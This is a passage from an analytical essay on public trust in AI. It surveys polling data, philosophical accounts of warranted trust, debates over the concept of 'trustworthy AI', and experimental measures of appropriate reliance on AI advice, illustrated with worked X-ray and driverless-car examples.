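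The polling company Gallup published a more positive result in the same month. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, Gallup's own account, adds that trust varied widely and that worry was high in Western countries. Gallup and Pew may both be right, because a person can feel positive about AI without being excited by it, and Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited.

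Polls about trust often measure trust in someone other than the AI system. In its 2026 survey, Pew asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. In seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans in November about the people who run AI companies. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) describes surveys in Europe and America in which people trusted the makers of AI less than AI itself. Ipsos found a similar difference in 2025, in figures that Stanford HAI reproduces. While 55% of people trusted AI not to discriminate, only 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

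Believing that AI is capable is also different from trusting it. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Most respondents thought China had overtaken the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust.

Some surveys ask about particular uses instead of "AI" in general. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analyzes answers from 29 countries about driverless cars, surgery by robots and the loss of jobs to AI. The table shows the question on cars alongside some of the others.

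| Survey | When | Who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 48,340 adults in 47 countries | How willing are you to trust AI (or a particular kind of AI)? | 46% willing |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | March to April 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? | 59% agree |
| Pew's global survey, in The News International | February to June 2026 | More than 50,000 people in 37 countries | Are you more concerned or more excited about AI? | Median of 37% more concerned |
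| Pew Research Center, US survey | June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does more use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned |
| Bautista and colleagues | Late 2022 to early 2026 | About 42,000 adults in 29 countries | How comfortable would you be "being transported in a driverless car"? | 57% uncomfortable |

Answers to a general question about trust in AI can be a poor guide to how people feel about particular uses. In the Melbourne survey, only 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, the second-lowest share of any country. Yet Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan were more comfortable than most with both driverless cars and robot surgeons. A government that looked only at the general score might try to reassure people about machines they already accept.

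Average trust also doesn't measure whether people's trust is deserved. Suppose a country has two medical chatbots, one accurate and one dangerous. The average is 50% whether everyone trusts only the accurate one or everyone trusts only the dangerous one. A campaign that raised the average to 100% would harm people in the first case, and in the second it would help only those who started using the accurate chatbot.

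Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In the Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. Ipsos (2026) likewise reports that attitudes in the countries it polls have shifted little since ChatGPT arrived. AI systems have become far more capable over the same period. If the answers mainly reflected how well people thought AI worked, they would probably have moved more.

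Finally, some people have no real choice about AI, so their trust cannot affect their use. In the Melbourne survey, only 42% of people were willing to trust AI that helps managers decide whom to hire and promote, but a job applicant who distrusts such software can hardly avoid it except by not applying. Other people don't know that they are using AI. About 90% of respondents used social media, and 47% were unaware that it relies on AI. Even employees who choose to use AI may feel pushed, as 48% worried about being left behind if they did not. Raising these people's trust might make them feel better, but it would bring them few of the benefits claimed in the adoption argument. It might also make them less likely to complain when a system treats them badly.

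### Driverless cars and the case for raising trust

There is still a good case for raising trust in some systems. If people underrate a system that does a job better than what they use now, and so refuse it, they suffer harm it would have prevented. The public may well underrate AI in some fields. In a 2024 Pew survey that Stanford HAI summarizes, 84% of AI experts but only 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years. The experts know more about AI, but they also work on it and may be too hopeful.

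Driverless cars are a stronger example because they have a safety record. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has found in published analyses of its own crashes that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would be over the same distance.

In the survey by Bautista and colleagues, 57% of people were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a driverless car, choosing 0 to 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. Discomfort was above average in the United States. If Waymo's analyses are right, an American who takes an ordinary taxi because she is afraid of a crash is choosing the more dangerous ride. Persuading her to trust Waymo would make her safer, so it would serve both policy aims.

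However, Waymo produced the safety evidence and profits when people believe it. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable and which crashes count as causing injury. These choices may all be reasonable, but a cautious passenger could fairly want an independent check.

The poll has a better claim to neutrality, since research institutions in each country carried it out, but it does not measure how people judge Waymo. It named no company, and most respondents lived in countries where Waymo carried no passengers. The American interviews took place in 2024, before Waymo had driven many of its miles. Some people may also accept that the cars are safe but dislike giving up control. In the cities where Waymo operates, many people do ride in its cars.

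A good record on one type of road is also weak evidence about another. Waymo's public service ran on city streets for years before it offered freeway rides, so a person could reasonably have trusted it in the city but not yet on the freeway. A campaign to raise trust in driverless cars in general would not distinguish between types of road, and it would also help any competitor whose cars crash more often. Independent crash figures for each company and type of road could raise passengers' trust where the cars are safe and lower it where they are not.

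## Philosophical accounts of warranted trust

Crash figures can show how safe a driverless car is, but many philosophers deny that safety is enough to warrant trust in it, because they think trust involves more than expecting something to work. Durán and Pozzi's (2025) survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as a belief that the other party means well. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, and so about what a government would have to bring about before it could call the public's trust warranted.

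Philosophers also use "warranted" in a wide sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust applies the word to trust that is justified, well grounded or merely plausible. This includes trust that was not caused by the trustworthiness of the person or thing trusted.

### Goodwill

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which set the terms of the modern debate, distinguishes trust from reliance by how people react when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant's neighbors relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Someone who trusts a friend can be betrayed, because she is counting on the friend's goodwill towards her.

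Baier also imagines a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. People may have to keep buying there. They can rely on new security guards to deter poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. But they trust the shopkeeper only if they also think he wants his customers to be safe.

Baier first approximates trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". It is reasonable when a person has good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at least no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. Her later lectures, *Trust*, add a belief in the other's competence. The trusted party must also stay within what the other person has entrusted to them. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has not been trustworthy, even if she meant well.

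A policy based on this account would have to make sure that those with power over things people care about have goodwill toward those people. Laws cannot do that directly. People could rely on a company that protects its users only because it fears a fine, but they would have no more grounds to trust it than to trust a poisoner who stays away because of the guards. Governments can still punish indifference when they find it and warn the public about it.

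Raising trust could not count as success by itself. Baier points out that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust just as justice and fellowship do, and that "trust-busting can be a morally proper goal". As a test of proper trust, she suggests that it should survive both parties' becoming aware of it. Suppose a chatbot's users would stop confiding in it if they learned what its maker did with their conversations. A campaign to increase their trust in the company would only make their position worse.

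Onora O'Neill objected to Baier's emphasis on goodwill, arguing that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. Most theorists have since given up that emphasis, as Nguyen reports in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, but many still hold that trust concerns something in the other person's mind. Karen Jones, for example, holds that when we trust people, we expect them to be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. On her account, a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to follow through.

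On Jones's view, a policy would have to produce organizations that respond when people depend on them. A hospital might do this by giving patients someone to call who can change an automated decision. But responding to what people count on is not always good for them. Durán and Pozzi describe a case from the philosopher Philip Nickel in which doctors overprescribe drugs, such as antibiotics for a common cold, because they fear breaching their patients' trust. The patients' trust is misplaced, since prescribing antibiotics for a cold is not a sign of a trustworthy doctor. A clinic that measured its success by how much patients trusted it would have reason to keep writing these prescriptions.

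### Interests and commitments

The political theorist Russell Hardin based trust on self-interest rather than goodwill. He argued that we have grounds to trust people whose interests include our own, often because they want the relationship to continue. A mechanic who depends on repeat customers has a reason to repair their brakes properly even if he does not care about them.

Governments can do more with this account, because they can change what is in a company's interest. Liability for injuries, for instance, makes a developer lose money when its users are harmed. Raising trust would count as success if the incentives had improved first and people trusted companies more as a result. A campaign that didn't change the incentives would get people to trust companies that had no more reason than before to look after them. Some companies' interests also only partly include those of their users.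 A free service funded by advertising needs its users to keep watching, whether or not it benefits them.

For Katherine Hawley, to trust people is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it, whether they act from kindness, self-interest or some other motive. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but she never promised to come, so the owner has no grounds to feel betrayed when she stops. Hawley also distinguishes distrust from a lack of trust. Most people, for example, neither trust nor distrust their doctor to fix their car. Durán and Pozzi explain that distrust carries a moral criticism, while a mere lack of trust does not.

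On this account, a trustworthy party is careful about taking on new commitments and diligent about keeping old ones. Governments could require developers to state what each product will do, forbid them to promise more than they have tested, and enforce the promises. If the maker of the fracture-detection software had advertised that the software could rule out fractures, and then withdrew the claim because its tests did not support it, the company would become more trustworthy. But doctors might well trust the software less, which would count as a failure under a policy of raising trust.

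Hawley's account fits products less well in one respect. A driverless car that refused every destination would leave no commitment unfulfilled, but hardly anyone would call it trustworthy. People want machines to accept tasks as well as carry them out.

### Evidence

O'Neill's account comes closest to the aim of matching trust to trustworthiness. She argues that people should place trust where they have evidence that the other party is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and refuse it elsewhere. She rejects the idea that society should simply want more trust.

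Durán and Pozzi show why the evidence matters with the case of Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without medical qualifications, until a court convicted her of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they had no information that gave them reason not to. Anyone who had surveyed them might have found high trust and concluded that nothing was wrong.

For O'Neill, a policy would have to give ordinary people evidence that they can understand and use and that would look different if the party they are asked to trust were dishonest or incompetent. She doubts that audits and disclosure always provide such evidence. A rise in trust counts as success only if people are responding to this evidence, and a fall is equally a success if the evidence is unfavorable. A dependable check on Alemi's qualifications would have served her patients by destroying their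 trust in her.

O'Neill's three qualities (competence, honesty and reliability) apply awkwardly to software. A tool for reading X-rays can be competent and reliable, at least in the sense that it finds fractures consistently, but honesty seems to belong to the people who report its test results. Someone deciding whether to trust the tool therefore needs evidence about both the tool and those people.

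### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen accepts that people sometimes trust in the ways Baier and Jones describe, but argues that there is another kind of trust, which can be directed at objects as well as people. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable. A climber trusts her rope when she stops wondering whether it will hold, and most people trust the ground in the same way. Someone who tests each step while crossing a field full of gopher holes relies on the ground without trusting it.

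Nguyen regards unquestioning trust as part of a reasonable strategy for coping, because people have too little time and attention to question everything. It lets them build outside things into their own thinking and activity. For example, someone who simply goes to the events her online calendar lists is using it almost as part of her memory. Nguyen argues that this is why people talk of betrayal when a rope snaps or the ground gives way, much as they feel betrayed by a failing memory or shaking hands.

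The account mostly describes what trust is and gives less guidance on when people ought to trust. It still matters for policy, because raising this kind of trust means getting people to ask fewer questions. That saves them effort when the system is good but removes a protection when it is not. A government would therefore have to ensure that whatever people stop questioning is good enough, and that something prompts them to start questioning again when conditions change.

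One of Nguyen's examples shows how a warning can lower people's trust in something without stopping them from using it. A manual on trail running tells runners not to trust wooden bridges, stiles or the churned-up ground beside them. Runners often have nowhere else to step, so the manual advises them to slow down, take care and speed up again on the other side. A similar warning about a chatbot might tell lawyers to keep using it for drafts but to look up every case it cites. If the warning worked, they would trust the chatbot less but use it just as much.

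### Whether a machine can be trustworthy

Most of these accounts take people or organizations as the objects of trust, and some philosophers conclude that "trustworthy AI" makes no sense. Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group behind the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but in 2019 he called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes his warning that good, robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. Metzinger also called the trustworthy AI story a marketing narrative, which is a separate objection because a company could use a sensible concept for marketing.

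Mark Ryan made the fullest version of the argument in 2020. *In AI We Trust* (Pedeferri, 2021) explains that Ryan was challenging the expert group's assumption that AI is the kind of thing people can trust. Ryan divides accounts of trust into three types. Affective accounts require the trusted party to act out of goodwill, which an AI system does not have. Normative accounts require the trusted party to be morally responsible for what it does, and an AI system cannot be. Rational accounts require only that the person predict how the trusted party will behave. An AI system can meet that standard, but Ryan argues that this is reliance rather than trust. He recommends the term "reliable AI" instead.

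*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning behind such objections. On this argument, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps its moral obligations. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, and calling one untrustworthy is the same kind of mistake as giving a color to a number.

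*Making Trust Safe for AI?* objects that accounts limiting trust to agents also restrict people's ability to distrust things that are not agents. This consequence counts against those accounts. Under them, a job applicant who thinks that screening software will treat her unfairly could not say that she distrusts it. She could call it unreliable, but it may be very reliable at doing what the employer wants. Metzinger and Ryan could answer that she should distrust the employer, which is often right. But she may think that the employer means well and does not know how the software treats people like her.

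The first premise is also open to dispute. O'Neill's patient trusts a doctor without expecting goodwill, and Hawley's account requires only commitments. Freiman describes a reply by Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who point out that people speak of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. If Ryan replies that people are speaking loosely or using the word in a different sense, then the argument shows only that AI cannot be trustworthy in one sense, and the expert group may have meant another.

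Some philosophers keep the first premise and argue that we trust the people behind the machine. On this view, someone who crosses a bridge is trusting the people who built and maintain it. Joanna Bryson, for example, argues that companies can record who did what to an AI system and why, and that people should be able to hold those companies to account when the system causes damage. Nguyen replies that trust in a thing can differ from trust in its makers. A climber may trust a rope's manufacturer completely and still need to decide whether the rope will hold after years of use. Nguyen adds that the builders of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work.

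Freiman largely agrees with the critics about the risks. People who call a machine trustworthy may come to treat it as responsible for what it does, which could make it harder to hold anyone liable for the damage. But Freiman expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to stay in use whatever philosophers say, since it already appears in laws and official documents. He wants them to focus less on replacing it and more on how trust forms in a democracy, and on what people's distrust reveals about power and injustice. This practical answer does not refute Metzinger's point about the concept.

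Zanotti and colleagues defend the concept of trustworthy AI. They treat trust between people and trust in AI as two different things with a common core, so AI need not have human qualities to be trustworthy. They also reject purely rational accounts, which make it hard to tell a trustworthy system from one that merely works. They think "trustworthy" should cover the ethical side of a system's design and use. *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that the objection to the concept rests on two assumptions, one about how trustworthy AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether "trust" in AI is meant literally. Giving up either one, it argues, is enough to answer the objection.

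Part of this dispute is about words. If governments adopted Ryan's term, they would still have to ask whether people rely on the right systems, and the two policy aims would conflict in the same cases. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* suggests that the choice of concept would not matter if everyone shared it and knew what they were doing. But people don't share one, so the choice of term affects what they expect. "Reliable" may leave out fairness and privacy, while "trustworthy" may suggest that the machine can answer for its mistakes.

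### What a machine is for

Anyone who thinks that machines can be trustworthy has to explain how a trustworthy machine differs from a reliable one. Some philosophers do this by defining trustworthiness, in both people and machines, as a strong disposition to fulfill one's obligations. On this view, a machine's obligations come from its function, just as a person's come from promises, jobs, and other sources.

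A machine can have two kinds of function. One is what its designers intend it to do, and the other is what earlier machines of its type did that was useful enough for people to keep making them. The two usually coincide, but they conflict if a company designs a cancer detector to ignore the most common tumors. Even though the detector does what its designers intended, it is untrustworthy, because people make cancer detectors to find tumors, and on this account the function with a history of success overrides the designers' intentions.

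This account gives a reason for the long lists of qualities in AI guidelines. A quality such as safety or explainability belongs on the list for a particular system if the system needs it to fulfill its obligations. Legislators could use the account to write different standards for different kinds of product. If people trusted products more because companies met those standards, the rise in trust would count as success.

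However, the account fails when a system's function is bad for the person using it. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, are built to keep people watching or buying. They do this well, which is a large part of why companies keep making them. They fulfill both kinds of function, so they count as trustworthy under this account, even though some encourage compulsive use or lead people towards increasingly extreme material.

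The problem is worse when two systems are compared. Suppose one company designs its system both to hold people's attention and to reduce political polarization, but it reduces polarization only slightly. A rival designs its system only to hold attention, and it succeeds. The rival's system then counts as more trustworthy, because it fulfills all its functions while the first system falls short of one. That is the wrong result, since even a small reduction in polarization should count in a system's favor.

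Systems like these led people to call for trustworthy AI, so a definition of trustworthiness that includes them is of little use to a regulator. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly treats distrust as justified when someone uses a system against a person's interests. A campaign that persuaded people to trust a well-functioning recommender system would benefit the platform and harm its users.

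One way to repair the account is to derive a machine's obligations from its role in a human practice. In medicine, a diagnosis should help patients understand their condition and decide what to do, so somebody has to explain it to them. A diagnostic tool need not explain the diagnosis if the doctors can. But if the doctors leave so much of the thinking to the tool that they no longer understand their patients' cases, the tool becomes obliged to explain. This version excludes a system that exploits its users, provided that the practice is decent, but an unjust practice could still give a machine unjust obligations.

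In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock take institutions as their model. They limit their account to AI that helps decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a penalty, such as a loan or a prison sentence. They consider such a system trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. The last requirement brings the account close to O'Neill's. It also means that an excellent system would not be trustworthy if its makers kept their test results secret, even though its users might do very well.

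### Trustworthy but not trusted

In 2025 Giacomo Zanotti argued that people's actual trust should be neither the goal of responsible AI design nor the focus of AI ethics. This is consistent with *Keep trusting!*, an earlier paper on which he was lead author, which defended the idea of trustworthy AI but did not argue for more trust in it. The abstract of his 2025 paper, available in OwnYourAI's summary on its company website, *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted*, gives three reasons.

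People's trust depends on many contextual and non-rational influences that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is, which is a good reason not to treat high trust as proof of quality. It is a weaker reason to ignore trust altogether, because people can also reject good advice. The clinicians whom Choudhury and colleagues tested rejected some correct recommendations, and making the software more trustworthy would not help patients whose doctors kept rejecting its advice.

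Zanotti's second reason is that some widely used ways of fostering trust are ethically questionable. This rules out manipulation, but accurate information about a good system also leads people to trust it. A policy of matching trust to trustworthiness can provide that information and avoid the questionable methods.

The third argument is that trust may lead people to rely on AI without monitoring it, even though the risks of AI are often considerable and largely unknown. If trusting and monitoring always conflict, then every increase in trust makes a system less safe, even when the system deserves that trust. Whether they conflict depends partly on what trust is.

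One definition of trust rules out monitoring. Zanotti and colleagues describe work on medical AI by Ferrario and colleagues, who say that a doctor trusts a system when she is willing to rely on it without gathering further information about its abilities. At first she relies on the system while updating her beliefs about how well it performs, and she trusts it only once she stops updating them.

In Nguyen's less strict version, trust is a general disposition not to question something. It comes in degrees and can survive an occasional question. A climber, for example, can inspect her rope every evening and forget about it on the cliff. *Caveat usor* (2023) also accepts that people can trust AI by ceasing to question it, but argues that nobody should trust an AI system blindly, however well designed, because trusting is always risky. Periodic checks would limit that risk without requiring people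 to doubt the system constantly.

Someone who checks a system only occasionally is still vulnerable to its mistakes, as trust requires. If a doctor checked one in twenty of the X-rays that software read for her, she would still depend on the software for the other nineteen. If she re-examined every X-ray as carefully as she would have without the software, she would hardly be vulnerable to its mistakes and would not need to trust it.

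The person who trusts a system also need not be the one who monitors it. Suppose that fracture-detection software normally gets 2% of X-rays wrong, and that each month a hospital has a specialist re-read 50 chosen at random. The hospital suspends the software if the specialist finds four or more errors. At the normal error rate, the hospital would suspend it by chance in about 2% of months. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, the hospital would have about a 75% chance of catching the problem in the first month. The doctors could use the software without constantly questioning it. Their trust would be better founded because someone else was checking the software, and they would tend to lose that trust if the software became unreliable.

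The conflict between trusting a system and checking it is much harder to avoid when the same person has to do both. Rules on human oversight often ask the user of a system to watch for its mistakes. In the Melbourne survey, employees who trusted AI more were less likely to evaluate its output critically, and experiments on automated aids have had similar results. A campaign that raised trust among the people responsible for oversight could therefore make them worse at it. So Zanotti's claim is right about the person overseeing the system, but not about a whole hospital or society.

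Dividing the work also carries a risk that everyone will assume someone else is checking. A hospital may trust the developer to test each update, while the developer trusts the hospital to report errors. If neither does, no checks support the doctors' trust, even though each party has a reason for its confidence.

### The company behind the system

Even perfect monitoring of a system's errors would miss some of what people have to fear from AI. Angel criticizes the shift from trusting companies to trusting products, discussed earlier in connection with the AI Act, and argues that the usual methods of governing AI reinforce it. Audits, benchmarks and safety evaluations measure how a system performs but reveal much less about how the company that owns it behaves. Privacy lawyers, by contrast, wanted companies that hold people's data to have fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty like a trustee's),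 which would apply even if the company's software never made a mistake.

Unlike Metzinger's complaint, Angel's would still apply if everyone agreed that machines can be trustworthy, because it concerns what people overlook when they describe machines that way. Angel defines a relationship of trust by three features, two of which are unequal power and vulnerability. In Angel's view, people are vulnerable to manipulation and to the destabilizing of their democracy as well as to faulty products.

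Baier's account supports Angel's focus on the company. For Baier, trusting someone means giving them some control over a thing one values and some discretion about how to look after it. An X-ray tool has little discretion, but its developer has a good deal, because it decides what happens to the scans, when to change the software, and what to charge once a hospital depends on the tool. A hospital that tested only the tool's accuracy would examine only a small part of what it was entrusting to the developer.

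Angel agrees with critics who objected that the earlier work on privacy made trust a matter between individuals and companies and lent legitimacy to corporate power. A duty of loyalty, for instance, may make a company treat its users better while leaving it just as dominant. Angel therefore wants governments to look beyond individual companies to the whole arrangement that lets AI develop and spread, and does not conclude that people should simply go back to trusting companies.

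That goes further than most proposals for governing AI, but it need not replace testing AI systems. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, recommend measures on the design of AI assistants, the practices of the organizations behind them, and governance by third parties. A well-behaved company can still make a product that injures people, and regulators have to test the product to find out whether it is dangerous. The risk Angel identifies arises when regulators test only the product and then call it trustworthy AI. A hospital's patients may then take a certificate of its software's accuracy as a reason to trust the developer with their records, even though nobody has examined how the developer handles them.

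## How warranted trust is defined and measured

To judge whether trust in a tool is warranted, one must first state what people trust it to do, because a test of its accuracy is no evidence about anything else they may be relying on. Computer scientists have based a formal definition of warranted trust on this point and proposed an experiment to detect such trust. Other researchers measure decisions rather than attitudes, comparing how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice.

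### Trust in a stated contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in terms of a "contract", an idea based partly on Hawley's account of commitments. A contract here is any expectation, stated or not, about what an AI model will do, such as giving correct answers or keeping personal data private. The model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the model to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. She distrusts the model if she believes it cannot keep the contract and refuses to be vulnerable for that reason.

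A person can therefore trust software for one task and distrust it for another. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and also sure that it will crash on long ones full of images. They also suggest using the requirements in the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* as separate contracts. Anyone who calls a system trustworthy would then have to say which requirements it meets.

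When the contract is that a model will be correct, Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust depends on whether users can see what separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and not on its overall accuracy. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right about half of all applicants, no better than a coin toss. If its mistakes are random, its predictions are useless to a loan officer. But if it is right about 80% of homeowners and 20% of renters, and the two groups are equally large, an officer who knows this can follow the model for homeowners, do the opposite for renters, and be right 80% of the time. The conclusion still seems too strong, since a person can reasonably trust a tool that is right 99% of the time without knowing which 1% it gets wrong. But when a tool is mediocre, it can be more important to know where it fails than how often.

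Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust covers only trust in the model. They treat trust in the developer as trust between people, and they don't think the definition applies there, because a person who is able and willing to keep a promise may still fail through bad luck. The definition therefore can't be used to judge whether the public's trust in an AI company is warranted, which was Angel's main concern.

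### Trust that matches by luck

On this account, trustworthiness causes trust if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change people's trust in it. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

The standard example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. The interface does not make the model more accurate, but polished interfaces and accurate models tend to go together because a company with a large budget can afford both. The user will therefore often be right to think the model is accurate. Her trust is still unwarranted, because it would stay the same if engineers made the model worse and left the interface alone.

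She might reply that she is reasoning well, because if attractive screens usually come with accurate models, an attractive screen is evidence of accuracy. This is true as long as companies with poor models don't copy the screen, which is much easier to copy than accuracy.

Jacovi and colleagues sometimes use "warranted" and "calibrated" interchangeably. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) distinguishes calibration from *resolution*, which is how closely trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness. Suppose two doctors use a tool that is right 90% of the time, until an update lowers its accuracy to 70%. The accuracy each doctor expects is a rough measure of her trust.

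| | Tool's accuracy | First doctor expects | Second doctor expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| After the update | 70% | 90% | 55% |

The first doctor judges the tool by its screen, so her trust was calibrated before the update only by luck. The second doctor reads the published test results and always subtracts 15 points to be safe. Her trust is warranted in the causal sense because it follows the tool's real quality, but it is never calibrated.

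A policy of matching trust to trustworthiness aims at calibration, and the first doctor would have met that standard on the day before the update. But AI products change often, and a match that depends on luck is unlikely to last through many updates. The second doctor's habit is easier to correct, since someone only has to persuade her to stop subtracting 15 points.

### Where warranted trust comes from

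According to Jacovi and colleagues, people can come to have warranted trust in a model in two ways. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the model's reasoning, much as a patient may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. The user must understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and that method must fit her own idea of good reasoning. For example, if she thinks software for judging essays should ignore the number of commas, she may trust it more once she sees that it does. Simplicity alone is not enough, because someone who knows nothing about medicine can follow every step of a short diagnostic flowchart without knowing whether the steps are sensible.

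*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behavior, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from real use, or a test on cases with known answers. Most people who trust an AI product for good reasons probably rely on such evidence, because they cannot inspect the product's reasoning.

Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the evaluation behind it. The test cases must have correct answers and resemble the cases users will meet, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and the score must measure whether the system fulfills the contract. The last condition is hard to meet for a contract such as fairness. Researchers have several formal measures of fairness, each capturing a different part of what people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy all of them, so a company could pass a fairness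 test while breaking the contract its users had in mind.

### A test in three steps

The causal definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how trustworthy it really is, and measure trust again. They can handicap the system, improve its predictions or replace it with a source that is always right. Jacovi and colleagues take the size of the change in trust as the level of warranted trust. For the tool with the attractive screen, researchers would make the predictions worse and keep the screen. If trust stayed the same, it depended on the screen or something else unrelated to accuracy.

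For the test to work, users need either time to notice the change in the system or information about it, because they can't react to a decline they don't know about. Researchers also need a comparison group whose system stays the same, since trust may change over time for other reasons.

The three-step test can also count an overreaction as warranted trust. If doctors' trust collapsed after a slight decline in a tool's accuracy, that large change would count as a high level of warranted trust. Comparing the change in trust with the change in the system would make more sense.

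The result also depends on what the researchers measure. The experiment with the deliberately useless chatbot came close to this test, but it compared two groups of people instead of the same people before and after. Trust depended heavily on the chatbot's quality when measured by people's ratings, but not detectably when measured by their behavior.

Participants must also have something at stake, or there is no trust to measure. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven collections of language tasks that researchers often use to study explanations of AI. They judged that only two or three involved both real effort for a person and serious consequences if the AI was wrong. They also think methods for testing whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped. Benk and Sokol observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) that researchers typically change the system and then measure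 how much people rely on it.

### Counting decisions

The simplest measures of reliance are how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) object in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that these figures mix two kinds of case. When a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation, the AI may have misled her into abandoning a correct judgment, or she may have been about to make the same mistake anyway.

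To separate the two, the researchers have people answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They ignore the cases in which the first answer and the advice agree. For the rest they define two measures:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person switches to the advice, out of all those in which her first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person keeps her answer, out of all those in which her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

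A perfect score is 100% on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

The measures are easy to misread one at a time. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, 100 people saw the AI's advice without any explanation. When the advice was wrong, they kept their first answer 72% of the time, a measure called relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. But they were about equally likely to change their minds whether the AI was right (30%) or wrong (28%). A simpler explanation is that they mostly stuck to their first answer.

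*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 experiments, found that 10 used the first measure and 9 the second. Some researchers also report how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer after disagreeing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, but neither formula depends on whether the advice was right, so a campaign to raise trust could increase both figures even for a useless system.

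Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice may make them look more stubborn on the two measures than they would be at work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and that in many real jobs people see the case and the advice together.

### A hundred X-rays

Suppose a doctor and a tool each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. Both are right in 58 cases, only the tool is right in 22, only the doctor is right in 12, and both are wrong in 8. Alone, the doctor would get 70 right and the tool 80. They disagree in 34 cases (the 22 and the 12), because with only two possible answers, they give the same answer when both are wrong. If the doctor keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with her, its advice can change her answer only in those 34 cases.

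At first she follows the tool in 11 of the 22 cases where it alone is right, and in 3 of the 12 where she alone is right. She scores 58 + 11 + 9 = 78. Then the developer gives the tool a more reassuring design. The table shows her results after this change and under some other ways of using the tool.

| | Follows the tool when only it is right | Follows the tool when only she is right | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Score |
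|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| At first | 11 of 22 | 3 of 12 | 50% | 75% | 78 |
| With the reassuring design | 15 of 22 | 8 of 12 | 68% | 33% | 77 |
| With better discrimination | 15 of 22 | 2 of 12 | 68% | 83% | 83 |
| Always follows the tool | 22 of 22 | 12 of 12 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Always knows who is right | 22 of 22 | 0 of 12 | 100% | 100% | 92 |

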